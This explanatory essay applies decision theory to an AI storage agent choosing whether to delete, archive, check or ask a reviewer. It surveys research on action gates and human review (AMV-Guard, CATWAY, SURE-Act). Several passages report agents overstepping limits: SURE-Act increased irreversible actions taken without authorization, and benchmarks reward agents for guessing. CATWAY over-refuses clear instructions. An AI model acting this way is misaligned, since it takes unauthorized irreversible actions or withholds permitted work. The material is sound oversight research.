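Whether a volume is in use is a yes-or-no question, so two models that are both wrong about it must agree. The important measure is how often they are wrong about the same volume. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) measured this kind of overlap in programs by repeating a 1986 experiment in which programmers independently wrote software to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. This time, five coding tools running 23 models wrote 69 versions in three programming languages. The 48 versions that passed 200 random tests then ran on a million further inputs.

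Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 115 such cases. Many versions contained the same geometrical mistake: they drew the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. Others failed because the written specification was ambiguous, and using a different model doesn't remove that ambiguity.

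A majority vote of three versions still did better than a single version, failing on an average of 131 inputs rather than 387. One very bad version accounts for more than half of the 387, and the other two members of a trio can outvote it. But the worst trios failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their members were wrong on each of those inputs.

An owner who buys a second opinion from another company should therefore check how often the two models have failed on the same past cases. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), counting providers or model families may overstate how different the models are.

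### Two possible failure rates

Suppose the storage agent's failure rate q is the same for every volume in the run and is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.019. The mean of q is 0.01, so p averages 0.99, which is the action threshold. The table compares this case with a known failure rate of 0.01.

| | Known rate of 1% | Either 0.1% or 1.9% for the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total of 1,000 deletions | 0 | 0 |
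| Chance of no wrong deletion in 100 | 37% | 53% |
| Chance of no wrong deletion in 1,000 | 0.004% | 18% |
| Standard deviation of wrong deletions in 1,000 | 3.1 | 9.5 |
| Chance of 20 or more wrong deletions in 1,000 | 0.3% | 22% |

The expected total is the same as at a known rate of 0.01, but a run without failures is more likely and the worst outcomes are worse. The agent gets through 100 deletions without a failure 90% of the time at the lower rate and 15% of the time at the higher rate, an average of 53%. At a known rate of 0.01, it does so 37% of the time (0.99^100). The average is higher because (1 − q)^n is a convex function of q, which falls steeply at first and then levels off as q rises. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least as high as its value at the average input.

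The number of failures in n deletions has the variance

n × E[q(1 − q)] + n² × Var(q).

For a thousand deletions, the variance is 9.8 + 81, or about 91. The first term comes from chance variation among independent events, and its share of the total shrinks as the run gets longer. The second comes from not knowing the rate. It grows with the square of n, so a longer run doesn't average it out.

If each volume's rate were drawn separately from 0.001 and 0.019, the run would behave exactly as it does with a known rate of 0.01. The uncertainty changes the run only because all the volumes have the same unknown rate.

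### How the threshold moves

For an owner who wants the highest expected total, the threshold stays at 0.99, since only the mean of p matters to her.

A risk-averse owner should demand a higher mean. Halevy and Feltkamp (2005), in *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty Aversion*, explain why with two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture. A player bets on a colour and wins 100 dollars for each ball of that colour she draws. If she thinks every mixture is equally likely, the urns are equally good for a single draw. But if she bets on two draws from the same urn, putting the first ball back, the known urn pays 0, 100 or 200 dollars with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, while the unknown urn pays each amount with a probability of about 1/3. Both urns pay 100 dollars on average, but the unknown urn's payoffs are more spread out, so a risk-averse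 player prefers the known urn and a risk-neutral one doesn't care.

If the storage agent's owner has constant absolute risk aversion with α = 0.0001, she is nearly indifferent to the risk of one deletion. For her, a thousand deletions at a known failure rate of 1% are as bad as losing about 510 for certain, while a thousand deletions with the two possible rates are as bad as losing about 4,400. The next table shows the mean p she should require if the higher failure rate is always 19 times the lower one, as in the example.

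| Deletions in the run | Threshold, known rate | Threshold for the mean, two possible rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9905 | 0.9905 |
| 100 | 0.9905 | 0.9908 |
| 1,000 | 0.9905 | 0.9926 |
| 10,000 | 0.9905 | 0.9946 |

When failures are independent, the length of the run does not matter to an owner of this type. With a shared error, her threshold rises toward 0.995 as the run gets longer. At that mean, she would find even the higher failure rate just acceptable, so in a very long run she decides almost as if the worse rate were certain.

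Under a risk budget, shared errors lower the threshold instead, because they make a run with no wrong deletions more likely for the same mean failure rate. If the owner accepts a 50% chance of at least one wrong deletion in 100, a known failure rate can be at most 0.69%. If the rate is equally likely to be either of two values, one again 19 times the other, the mean can be as high as 1.15%, so the threshold falls from 0.9931 to 0.9885. For the budget of 5% over 1,000 deletions, the change is negligible.

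This lower threshold depends on what the owner means by her limit. If she wants the chance of failure to stay below 50% whichever rate is true, the higher rate can't exceed 0.69%. The mean rate must then be below about 0.36%, which raises the threshold to 0.9964.

The agent with the uncertain rate also does better when failure is terminal. Suppose work worth 5,000 follows the hundred deletions, and a single failure would forfeit it. The agent reaches that work 53% of the time, compared with 37% at a known rate of 1%, and the difference is worth about 800. Or suppose the owner switches the agent off after its first wrong deletion, in a run of up to a thousand. At the higher rate it lasts about 53 deletions on average and loses an average of 9 on each. At the lower rate it lasts about 632 and gains an average of 9 on each. Because stopping cuts the bad runs short, the run is worth 2,600 on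 average, whereas at a known rate of 1% it is worth nothing.

That advantage disappears if a thousand copies delete their volumes at the same moment, since nobody can stop the others after the first failure. The effect of a shared error also depends on how many failures the owner can survive. A company that a single wrong deletion would ruin is better off with the shared error, but one that can survive 19 wrong deletions and not 20 is much worse off, with a 22% chance of ruin instead of 0.3%.

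### What a clean run teaches

With a known failure rate, a hundred clean deletions reveal nothing about the next one. With the two possible rates, they are strong evidence for the lower one, because it produces a clean run about six times as often. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the lower rate rises from 50% to

0.905 / (0.905 + 0.147) = 86%,

and the mean failure rate falls from 1% to about 0.35%. The next deletion, which was worth nothing on average before the run, is now worth about 6.5.

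A failure changes the estimate much more than a success does. If the first deletion fails, the probability of the higher rate jumps to 95%. If the first failure comes after a hundred clean deletions, the mean rate goes back up to about 1.5%, and the agent should stop deleting. One failure would leave the mean below 1% only if it came after at least 162 successes.

All the copies have the same error rate, so the owner can pool their records. One error-free deletion by each of a hundred copies is as informative as a hundred by a single copy. The pooled record is no longer a guide to the error rate once the owner changes the model or its instructions.

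An error rate can also be too high even when testing has found no errors. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, 21 of the 48 programs failed later despite passing all 200 tests, the worst of them on about 1% of the inputs.

All of this assumes that the owner would have noticed a failure. Suppose she learns of only one wrong deletion in ten during the period she can observe, because people open most of the volumes only once a year. After a hundred deletions without a complaint, the probability of the lower rate is only 54%, and the mean failure rate is still 0.92%. If no failure could have been noticed yet, the mean stays at 1%, however long the record is. An agent that deletes a thousand volumes in one afternoon finishes before anyone could notice a failure.

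### Rules for a probability known only as a range

The calculations so far gave each rate a probability of one half. Often the evidence supports only a range for p, say 0.981 to 0.999, and gives no good reason to assign particular probabilities to the values within it. Economists call this *ambiguity*, as opposed to risk, where the probabilities are known.

The standard example, from Daniel Ellsberg in 1961, uses the same two urns, with one draw from each. Many people prefer to bet on the known urn, whichever colour they bet on. No probability of drawing red from the unknown urn can justify this, because someone who thinks that probability is less than one half should prefer the unknown urn when betting on black.

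Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, proposed a rule that fits these choices. The decision maker calculates each option's expected utility under every probability distribution in a set, then chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. They derived this *maxmin* rule from conditions on preferences. One condition, uncertainty aversion, requires that a random mixture of two equally good options be at least as good as either, since mixing is a way of hedging.

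For the storage agent, the lowest expected payoff of a deletion is 9.81 − 18.81 = −9, at p = 0.981. Archiving has a payoff of 0 whatever p is, so the agent archives. Under the maxmin rule, the agent compares only the bottom of the range with the threshold of 0.99.

A less extreme rule comes from Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*. The decision maker does put weights on the possible probabilities, but dislikes variation in the resulting expected utilities. The value of an option is

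E[φ(expected utility under each possible p)],

where the outer average uses the weights and φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, only the mean matters, and the more sharply φ curves downward, the more the decision maker dislikes ambiguity. Klibanoff and colleagues see an advantage over maxmin in keeping beliefs (the weights) apart from attitudes (the curve). In the maxmin rule, a wide set of distributions may reflect poor evidence, a cautious temperament or both.

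They single out φ(x) = −e^(−βx)/β, which has constant ambiguity aversion β. The table applies this function to single deletions by an owner who is otherwise risk neutral. It uses only the two ends of the range, weights them equally at the start, and gives each value as an equivalent certain payoff.

| Rule | Value of a deletion at the start | After 100 clean deletions | Mean p at which deleting becomes worthwhile |
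|---|---|---|---|
| Mean only | 0 | 6.5 | 0.99 |
| Smooth, β = 0.01 | −0.4 | 6.3 | 0.9904 |
| Smooth, β = 0.1 | −3.6 | 3.7 | 0.9938 |
| Smooth, β = 1 | −8.3 | −7.0 | just under 0.999 |
| Maxmin | −9 | −9 | 0.999 |

Maxmin is the limit of the smooth rule as β grows. Its row also shows a serious weakness. Someone who is certain that p = 0.981 learns nothing from a clean run, so if the set of beliefs includes that certainty, no record will ever remove it. The value stays at −9 even after a thousand clean deletions, which would happen about once in 200 million runs of that length if p were 0.981. A designer who uses maxmin therefore needs another rule for discarding probabilities that the record has made incredible. The smooth rule doesn't need one, but somebody has to choose β, and owners have little basis for choosing between 0.01 and 1.

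### Assuming the worst of every decision

Maxmin can also exaggerate the danger of a run. Engineers met this problem in robust planning, where they look for the plan that does best if the uncertain quantities take their worst possible values. The usual methods choose the worst value for each situation separately. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) explains that this often makes the calculation manageable but allows the worst to happen everywhere at once, which is rare in practice.

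Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, instead limit how many quantities may deviate from their normal values. If each deviates independently, and the probabilities of deviating add up to A, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ the number of deviations is no more than

A + ⅓ ln(1/δ) × [1 + √(1 + 18A/ln(1/δ))].

Suppose each of a thousand volumes normally has a failure rate of 0.001, but has an independent 10% chance of having a rate of 0.019. Then A = 100, and for δ = 0.01 the formula gives 131 deviations. With 131 volumes at the higher rate and 869 at the lower one, the agent makes about 3.4 wrong deletions on average and earns about 6,600. If it assumes the higher rate for every volume, it expects 19 wrong deletions and a loss of 9,000, so it archives everything.

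The approach is still popular, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026). Mannor and colleagues showed that a planner who sees each deviation after it happens can find the best plan by backward induction, keeping count of how many deviations are still possible. The problem is computationally hard in general when the deviations are fixed in advance and the planner never observes them.

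But the bound assumes that errors are independent, and the measurements of language models give good reason to doubt that. If a single false belief determines the rate for every volume, there is a 10% chance that all thousand deviate, and a plan that allows for only 131 deviations does not cover that case. A sensible compromise is to count beliefs instead of volumes. If the agent relies on twenty beliefs, each covering fifty volumes, the designer can ask how the run would go if two or three of them were wrong.

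Judging each decision separately can also make an agent too bold. With β = 0.0001 and equal weights on 0.981 and 0.999, the smooth rule subtracts about 0.004 for ambiguity when it is applied to one deletion at a time, or about 4 over a thousand deletions. It subtracts about 3,600 when it is applied to the whole run, whose expected total is either 9,000 or −9,000. The whole run is the right unit because the shared error affects every deletion in it.

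### Plans that reverse themselves

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* that ambiguity-averse choices stop looking reasonable once a person has to make more than one. Their main example is another of Ellsberg's urns, which holds 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow in unknown proportions. One bet pays 10 if the ball is red or yellow, and another pays 10 if it is black or yellow. A maxmin player values the first at 6.67, because two thirds of the balls are certain to win. She values the second at 3.33, because there may be no yellow balls.

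Now she learns that the ball isn't yellow. The first bet wins only if the ball is red, and there may be no red balls, so its lowest value is 0. The second wins if the ball is black, which has a probability of at least one third, so its lowest value is still 3.33. She now prefers the second bet, although she preferred the first before she learned this. If she foresees the switch, she will avoid the information, even if it is free. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think most economists would call this absurd, and they extend the criticism to the smooth rule.

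Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, replies that the player gives up information because it would stop her from carrying out the plan she prefers, not because she fears information as such. She is weighing the value of knowing more against the value of commitment. Siniscalchi accepts that a theory can't allow every attitude to ambiguity and also require people both to carry out their plans and to ignore possibilities that no longer exist. In Siniscalchi's view, which of these to relax is a matter of preference, and none of the choices is irrational.

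Commitment is easier for software than for people because a designer can fix the whole policy before the run, including what the agent does after each possible result. The agent then follows that policy, even where reapplying the same decision rule midway would lead to a different choice. An agent that reapplies maxmin at every step might refuse to check a volume's access log even when checking takes no time or money, and few owners would want that.

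An owner who can put even rough weights on the possible failure rates can be careful about shared errors without an ambiguity rule. As Halevy and Feltkamp showed with the two draws, ordinary risk aversion about the total already makes her prefer the known rate, without creating such reversals. They add that a player who can alternate between red and black in the unknown urn can hedge, and then does better than with the known urn. The storage owner's nearest equivalent is to divide the volumes between models. If the models' failure rates were independent, using two would reduce the standard deviation of wrong deletions in a thousand from 9.5 to 7.1, and using ten would reduce it to 4.2. The reduction would be smaller if the models made the same mistakes.

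## Waiting, checking and asking before acting

So far, the agent has had to choose immediately between deleting a volume and archiving it permanently. But deletion is irreversible, and the agent can still delete an archived volume next month. If the agent will know more by then, archiving now is worth more than its immediate payoff of s = 0.

Suppose that waiting a month reduces the gain from a correct deletion from 10 to 9, and that anybody who needs the volume will ask for it within that month. At p = 0.995, deleting now earns 5 on average. An agent that waits deletes the volume only if nobody has asked for it, and earns 0.995 × 9, or about 8.96. It should delete at once only if

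10p − 990(1 − p) > 9p,

which means that p must be above 990/991, or about 0.999. The prospect of learning something has moved the threshold for immediate deletion from 0.99 to 0.999.

How far the threshold moves depends on how much the agent learns during the month. If only half of the needed volumes are requested within the month, the threshold is 0.998. If only a tenth are, waiting has no advantage and the threshold is 0.99 again. Someone who opens a volume once a year has about an 8% chance of needing it in any given month, so a month without a request is too little evidence about such volumes to justify the delay.

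### Option value and risk aversion

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied this effect in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which compares developing a natural area now with preserving it until people know more about the benefits. They showed that a planner who compares only the expected benefits will develop too readily. The planner should subtract *quasi-option value*, the value of the options that development destroys, from the expected benefits of developing. Claude Henry similarly showed in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty: The "Irreversibility Effect"* (1974) that a planner who replaces uncertain future payoffs with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

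Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one of their examples, a factory costs 1,600 dollars and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for 200 dollars now, and next year the price will change permanently to either 300 or 100 dollars, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now has an expected net value of 600 dollars. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an expected net value of 773 dollars, so the company should wait even though building now would be profitable on average.

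Dixit and Pindyck show that when a project's value fluctuates continuously, the company should invest only if the project is worth at least b/(b − 1) times its cost, where b is a number above 1 that falls as the project's value becomes more volatile. If the interest rate is 4% and the company forgoes income of 4% of the project's value each year by waiting, b is 2 at a volatility of 20% a year, so the project must be worth at least twice its cost. The threshold is 1.4 times the cost at a volatility of 10% and 3.7 times at 40%.

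These results don't depend on risk aversion, because every figure is an expected value. Risk aversion can make an owner more cautious even if she will never learn more about her volumes. Waiting has option value only if information will arrive that could change what the agent does and the agent can't freely undo the action. (An undo window provides some of the same benefit after the action.) An owner who hesitates over a deletion can tell the two motives apart by asking whether she expects to know more next month, because waiting has no option value if she doesn't.

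Delay can also destroy options. If an attacker is copying data from an exposed volume, every hour the agent waits allows more damage that nobody can undo. Sometimes an agent can learn only by acting. In the run with two possible failure rates, for example, archiving everything would have revealed nothing about the rate. The case for waiting is strongest when the information will arrive whatever the agent does.

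### A reviewer as a third option

The agent can also ask for information instead of waiting for it. Suppose a review reduces the payoff by 2, in the same unit as G and L, and the reviewer always knows whether anybody needs the volume. If the agent asks, it deletes the volume if nobody needs it and archives it otherwise, so its expected payoff is 10p − 2. Deleting without asking is better than asking when the expected loss from a wrong deletion, 990(1 − p), is below 2, which happens when p is above about 0.998. Asking is better than archiving without asking when 10p is above 2, which happens when p is above 0.2.

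A real reviewer makes mistakes. If she catches 80% of wrong deletions and approves all the right ones, asking earns 10p − 198(1 − p) − 2, because a fifth of wrong deletions still go through. The agent should then act alone when p is above about 0.9975, ask when p is between 0.9615 and 0.9975, and archive when p is below 0.9615.

| Success probability p | Delete | Ask a perfect reviewer | Ask a reviewer who catches 80% | Best choice, perfect reviewer | Best choice, 80% reviewer |
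|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | −840 | −0.5 | −168.8 | archive | archive |
| 0.9 | −90 | 7.0 | −12.8 | ask | archive |
| 0.97 | −20 | 7.7 | 1.8 | ask | ask |
| 0.995 | 5 | 7.95 | 7.0 | ask | ask |
| 0.999 | 9 | 7.99 | 7.8 | delete | delete |

The reviewer's mistakes barely change the upper limit but raise the lower one from 0.2 to 0.96, so it is worth asking only about volumes that are very likely to be unused, whereas a perfect reviewer would be worth asking even about some that are probably in use. If the reviewer also blocks 10% of correct deletions, the limits become about 0.966 and 0.996. A reviewer who catches less than about a fifth of wrong deletions isn't worth asking about any volume, even if she never blocks a correct one.

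Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, derive a similar upper limit for voice assistants, which may overhear a command meant for somebody else. If asking reduces the payoff by c, the assistant should act without asking when p is at least 1 − c/(G + L). With the storage numbers, this limit is again 0.998. Their formula assumes that asking always ends in the gain G, whereas asking about a needed volume ends in archiving, which earns nothing. The difference hardly matters near p = 1, but under their assumption asking would be worth 8 for every volume, and the agent would never archive without asking first. In their tests on recorded audio, explicit control over when to act cut the share of overheard speech that the assistant acted on from 41% to between 7% and 10%. The assistant still served 83% to 85% of valid requests, provided its questions got useful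 answers.

### Thousands of requests

A reviewer who catches 80% of wrong deletions in a short list may catch far fewer in a long one. Among a thousand volumes with p = 0.995, only about five deletions are wrong, so the reviewer would be right to approve nearly every request. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people searching cluttered images missed 30% of targets when only 1% of the images contained one, compared with 7% when half did.

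*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts in medical software. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so an override is not necessarily an error. But *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker et al., 2017) found that each additional reminder during a patient's visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood that the clinician accepted a reminder.

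Neither kind of evidence comes from people who approve an agent's commands, so an owner should measure how often her own reviewers catch wrong deletions. At p = 0.995, asking a reviewer is better than deleting without asking only if the reviewer catches more than 40% of wrong deletions. If the reviewer catches 70%, asking is worth about 6.5 per volume, compared with 5 for deleting without asking.

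The owner can measure how often a reviewer catches wrong requests, and perhaps raise that rate, by mixing in requests known to be wrong. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short practice periods with many targets and full feedback helped people stay alert when targets became rare again. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their previous answer. Some of the errors were hasty keystrokes, so it may help to hold each approved deletion for a moment so that the reviewer can take back the approval.

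The agent can also ask fewer questions. A reviewer's attention is limited, like a risk budget, and each question makes her less careful with the others. The loss counted for each question should include this effect. If that raises the loss from 2 to 5, the agent should ask a perfect reviewer only when p is between 0.5 and 0.995, instead of between 0.2 and 0.998. Questions are most useful for volumes near p = 0.99, where deleting and archiving have nearly the same expected loss. The owner also has to count requests across all copies of the agent.

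Some questions are much more valuable than others because one wrong belief can make many actions wrong. Suppose fifty deletions depend on the belief that "this team has moved its data elsewhere", which has a 0.5% chance of being wrong for all fifty. Asking a reviewer who can settle the belief prevents an expected loss of about 248 for a single fee of 2. If the agent asked about each of the fifty volumes separately, the fees would total 100 to prevent the same loss, and the reviewer would see fifty requests that all look alike.

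### Checks that cannot change the choice

The *value of information* is the expected gain from learning something before choosing. It equals the average payoff from choosing the best option after each possible answer, minus the payoff from choosing the best option without an answer. It is zero if the agent would make the same choice whatever the answer.

Suppose the agent consults the 80% reviewer about a volume with p = 0.9. If she rejects the deletion, the agent archives the volume. If she approves it, Bayes' rule raises p to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.02), or about 0.978, which is still below 0.99, so the agent should archive the volume anyway. It has paid 2 for nothing. An approval can lift p above 0.99 only if p was above 0.952 to begin with, and only above 0.9615 is the possible change of choice worth the fee. (The table's figure of −12.8 at p = 0.9 is even worse than −2 because it assumes that the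 agent obeys every approval.)

An agent's designer can easily make the mistake of valuing a check by how much it reduces the risk of the planned action. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that no check has a positive value by this measure. For example, at p = 0.995, the 80% reviewer approves 99.6% of deletions, which have a failure probability of about 0.1%, and rejects the other 0.4%, all of which are wrong. The average failure probability across all deletions is still 0.5%. The check helps only because the agent doesn't carry out the deletions she rejects.

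A check that is worthless alone can be useful in combination with another. Suppose L is 99,000 and p is 0.995, and the agent has two independent checks that cost 1 each and are right 90% of the time. After one favourable result, the expected loss from deleting is still well above the gain, so a single check can't change the decision to archive. Two favourable results justify deleting, and running the second check only if the first is favourable gives an average net gain of about 1.2. But if both checks rely on the same outdated record, the second adds no information and the agent shouldn't run either.

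### From acting to checking to declining

Wang and colleagues study agents that rely on memories from earlier sessions. In their example, a user gave a shipping address sixty days ago and nothing has contradicted it since. An agent can send routine documents to that address without checking it. Before shipping a valuable item, the agent should confirm the address, and decline to ship if it can't. The memory is equally reliable in both cases, so the agent can't decide when to check from a score based on the memory alone.

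Their main proposition describes how the best choice changes as the stakes rise. Let q be the probability that the memory is wrong. A check costs c and gives the right answer with probability r, which is above one half, whether the memory is right or wrong. After a favourable result, the probability that the memory is wrong falls to

q⁺ = q(1 − r) / [(1 − q)r + q(1 − r)],

and after an unfavourable one it rises to

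q⁻ = qr / [(1 − q)(1 − r) + qr].

Declining loses κ compared with a successful action, and acting on a wrong memory loses θ. The proposition gives two limits on θ, with θ₁ ≤ θ₂. The agent should act without checking when θ is below θ₁, check when it is between the limits, and decline without checking when it is above θ₂. Both limits lie between κ/q⁻ and κ/q⁺. Outside this range, checking has no value even if it involves no loss, because the agent should act even after an unfavourable result when θ is below κ/q⁻, and decline even after a favourable one when θ is above κ/q⁺. If checking loses too much, the limits coincide and the agent never checks.

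In the storage example, κ = G − s = 10 and θ = G + L. The limits below are for a volume with p = 0.995 and a check that costs 2 and is right 90% of the time.

| Loss L from a wrong deletion | Best choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| below 220 | delete | even an unfavourable result would leave deleting the better choice |
| 220 to 670 | delete | the result could change the choice, but the check gains less than 2 |
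| 670 to 13,900 | check first | the check gains more than 2 |
| 13,900 to 17,900 | archive | the result could change the choice, but the check gains less than 2 |
| above 17,900 | archive | even a favourable result would leave archiving the better choice |

Once the possible loss is large enough, this check is too unreliable to justify deletion. A perfect check that costs less than κ(1 − q), here 9.95, remains worthwhile however large the loss. An owner of irreplaceable data therefore needs better checks rather than more use of a mediocre one, and until she has them the agent should archive without asking.

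### A gate that chooses its own checks

Wang and colleagues built AMV-Guard, a system that sits between an agent's planner and its tools. When the agent proposes an action with lasting effects, AMV-Guard lists the facts the action relies on, estimates how likely each remembered fact is to be wrong, and runs the check with the highest value of information. It then recalculates and repeats. If no single check is worthwhile, it looks for a useful pair of checks. It allows the action only if the remaining expected loss and the probability of harm are both low enough.

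The main test used ToolSandbox, a simulated environment with working tools. An agent first collected facts, the researchers then secretly changed the environment in some cases, and the agent had to act from memory. Only some of the changes affected facts that mattered, and some of the available checks were noisy, contradictory or broken. The researchers ran the 640 test cases three times, with different results from the noisy checks. The static version in the table had the same estimates as AMV-Guard but chose all its checks before seeing any results.

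| Policy | Harmful actions approved at the gate | Average cost of checks | Cases in which some action went ahead | Harm by any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 66.7% | 0 | 100% | 68.8% |
| Run every usable check | 23.7% | 1.976 | 62.7% | 28.0% |
| Static version | 0% | 1.843 | 38.8% | 6.8% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.219 | 44.2% | 7.0% |

AMV-Guard cut the cost of checking by 33.9% compared with the static version and allowed more actions (44.17% against 38.83%). A policy that ran every usable check cost more, and it still allowed harm in almost a quarter of cases because it didn't account for the remaining expected loss before proceeding.

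About 7% of all runs still ended in harm. The gate checks whether the facts behind an action are true, so it can miss an action based on a misunderstanding of the task, and 6.25% of runs began with such a misunderstanding. The gate approved none of the roughly 400 harmful actions proposed, but even if those cases were independent, that result would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.7%.

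Other results were less favourable. Checking used 34% to 59% fewer resources with all three language models that Wang and colleagues tried, but the share of actions that went ahead rose with only one. It stayed the same with another and fell from 45.3% to 39.6% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In AppWorld, another simulated environment, where they could transfer only the core of the method, the gate let harmful actions through in 7.9% of cases, compared with 19% for an agent that always proceeded, but task success fell from 35.5% to 28%.

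The gate also depended heavily on its estimates. When the researchers gave it raw confidence figures instead of calibrated probabilities, it ran no checks and approved harmful actions in 65.8% of cases, nearly the same rate as an agent without a gate. In another experiment, they changed only the size of the loss. AMV-Guard checked none of the low-loss cases, 16% of the medium-loss cases and 63% of the high-loss cases. It approved no harmful actions in the high-loss cases, but it did so in 64.2% of the medium-loss cases, the same rate as a version that ignored the stakes. An owner who understates L would therefore get frequent harmful actions even from a gate that works as intended.

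### Other ways to decide when to ask

Three other systems divide the work differently between the language model and the program around it.

| System | Options | Source of the estimates | What makes the choice | How it counts a serious error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMV-Guard | act, check, decline | a model fitted to past cases | a program | by type of failure |
| CATWAY | execute, ask, refuse | repeated answers and ratings from a language model, fitted to labelled cases | a program | 20 times an unnecessary question |
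| Calibrate-Then-Act | explore further, commit | a calibrated confidence or a trained predictor | the language model | only as a lost reward |
| SURE-Act | ask, search, act reversibly, act irreversibly | a small model trained on the outcomes of each option | a program that can override the agent | as much as one failed task |

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies the threshold rule to robots that receive instructions in words. An instruction may be clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe. Executing an unsafe instruction has a loss of 20, and refusing a clear one has a loss of 4. Asking has a loss of 1 if the instruction is clear and 2 if it is unsafe. If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, these losses imply that the robot should execute it when the probability that it is clear exceeds 18/19 (about 0.947), refuse it when that probability is below 0.4, and ask in between. Asking is worthwhile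 only if the loss from asking, plus the expected loss from the decision after the reply, is below the expected loss of the best immediate choice, which is again a value-of-information comparison.

To estimate the probabilities, CATWAY prompts the language model with the same question ten times and has it rate the instruction's ambiguity, feasibility and risk. Derner fitted the method to 432 household instructions, then tested it unchanged on 441 new ones. Its average loss across three small models, each with and without reasoning, was 0.28, compared with 0.83 for a simple prompt for a decision and 0.57 for one that also listed all the losses.

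CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions, even when a scripted person answered its question with "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead." The prompts also executed very few, so most of CATWAY's improvement over them came from making fewer mistakes of other kinds. But CATWAY executed only 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% for the simple prompt, and it calls the language model eleven times per decision. In other settings, simpler gates that Derner fitted to the same data did about as well.

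The ratings mattered because the ten answers were usually identical. When a vote is unanimous, the estimated probability of error comes almost entirely from the smoothing formula, which assigns a small probability to answers that never appeared. With a gate based only on votes, that small probability was enough to make two of the six model versions ask about every clear instruction. A storage agent that polls its model ten times per volume would face the same problem at a threshold of 0.99.

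*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) leaves the decision to the language model but gives it explicit probabilities. In one puzzle, a prize is in one of three boxes. The model can guess immediately or open boxes first, and each box it opens multiplies the eventual prize by a factor γ. The best policy is to guess as soon as one box's probability exceeds γ. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, followed this policy in 23% of 100 puzzles without the probabilities and in 94% with them. With its reasoning switched off, it followed the policy in only 20%, even with the probabilities.

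This result and the one for Derner's cost-stating prompt suggest that a model can often weigh costs against probabilities if it has both, and that supplying the costs alone is not enough. But the gains were much smaller in more realistic tasks. When the model could look up answers to factual questions, giving it a calibrated estimate of its own knowledge raised its average reward from 0.283 to 0.293. In a file-reading task, training with explicit probabilities raised the reward from 0.259 to 0.268. A wrong answer in these tasks earns nothing but does no damage, so L is zero, and the experiments don't show how the model would handle an irreversible loss.

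SURE-Act, from *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), overrides an agent's choices using a small model that predicts success, cost and critical errors for each kind of move. A critical error here is an irreversible action without the necessary authorization. To train the model, Liu, Jiao and colleagues saved the state of ToolSandbox at 1,036 points during an agent's work. From each point they ran every permitted kind of move once, including those the agent hadn't chosen, and let the agent finish the task, which produced 3,115 outcomes.

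On 89 task families that were new to the system, SURE-Act raised the average benchmark score by 0.022 to 0.058, depending on the size of the agent's model. Only two model sizes have intervals that account for differences between task families, and those intervals include zero. Critical errors became more frequent in every evaluation that reported them. The training objective weights a critical error the same as one failed task, whereas a wrong deletion loses 99 times what a correct one gains, so a storage owner can take little reassurance from these results.

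SURE-Act also chose to ask in only 0.36% of decisions. Liu and colleagues tested it on 24 pairs of cases. In one case of each pair, a missing fact was in the environment, where a search would find it. In the other, only the user knew the fact, so the system had to ask. The system preferred searching in every case, wherever the fact was. Intervening at nearly every step lowered the score by 0.071. The system helped only when it returned control to the agent after proposing the same kind of move three times in a row.

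SURE-Act scored 0.144 higher than a decision rule adapted from one part of Calibrate-Then-Act. That rule overrode the agent at every step, mostly to ask questions, so the comparison shows how harmful constant questions can be but not which complete system is better.

Benchmarks may also discourage agents from asking questions. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points out that many benchmarks give credit only for completed tasks. If a success earns 1 and both a failure and a pause earn 0, then L = 0 and s = 0. The formula for p* then gives a threshold of zero, so an agent trained to do well on such a benchmark should guess every time.

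Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose blocking an action whenever a specific requirement is missing, with a response that depends on what is missing. If the agent lacks a detail, it asks for it. If it can't confirm the state of the system, it runs one limited check and hands the task over if the check fails. If it lacks permission for a serious step, it explains the consequences and requests approval. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven model families, enforcing such rules blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and let 75% to 92% of authorised tasks proceed.

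At the lower end of both ranges, the storage agent should rely on such a guard only for volumes with p between about 0.943 and 0.997, even if the guard costs nothing to run. If p is lower, the agent should archive the volume regardless of the guard's output. If p is higher, the guard would block so many correct deletions that the agent would do better without it.

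## Guarantees when the chance of harm must be learned

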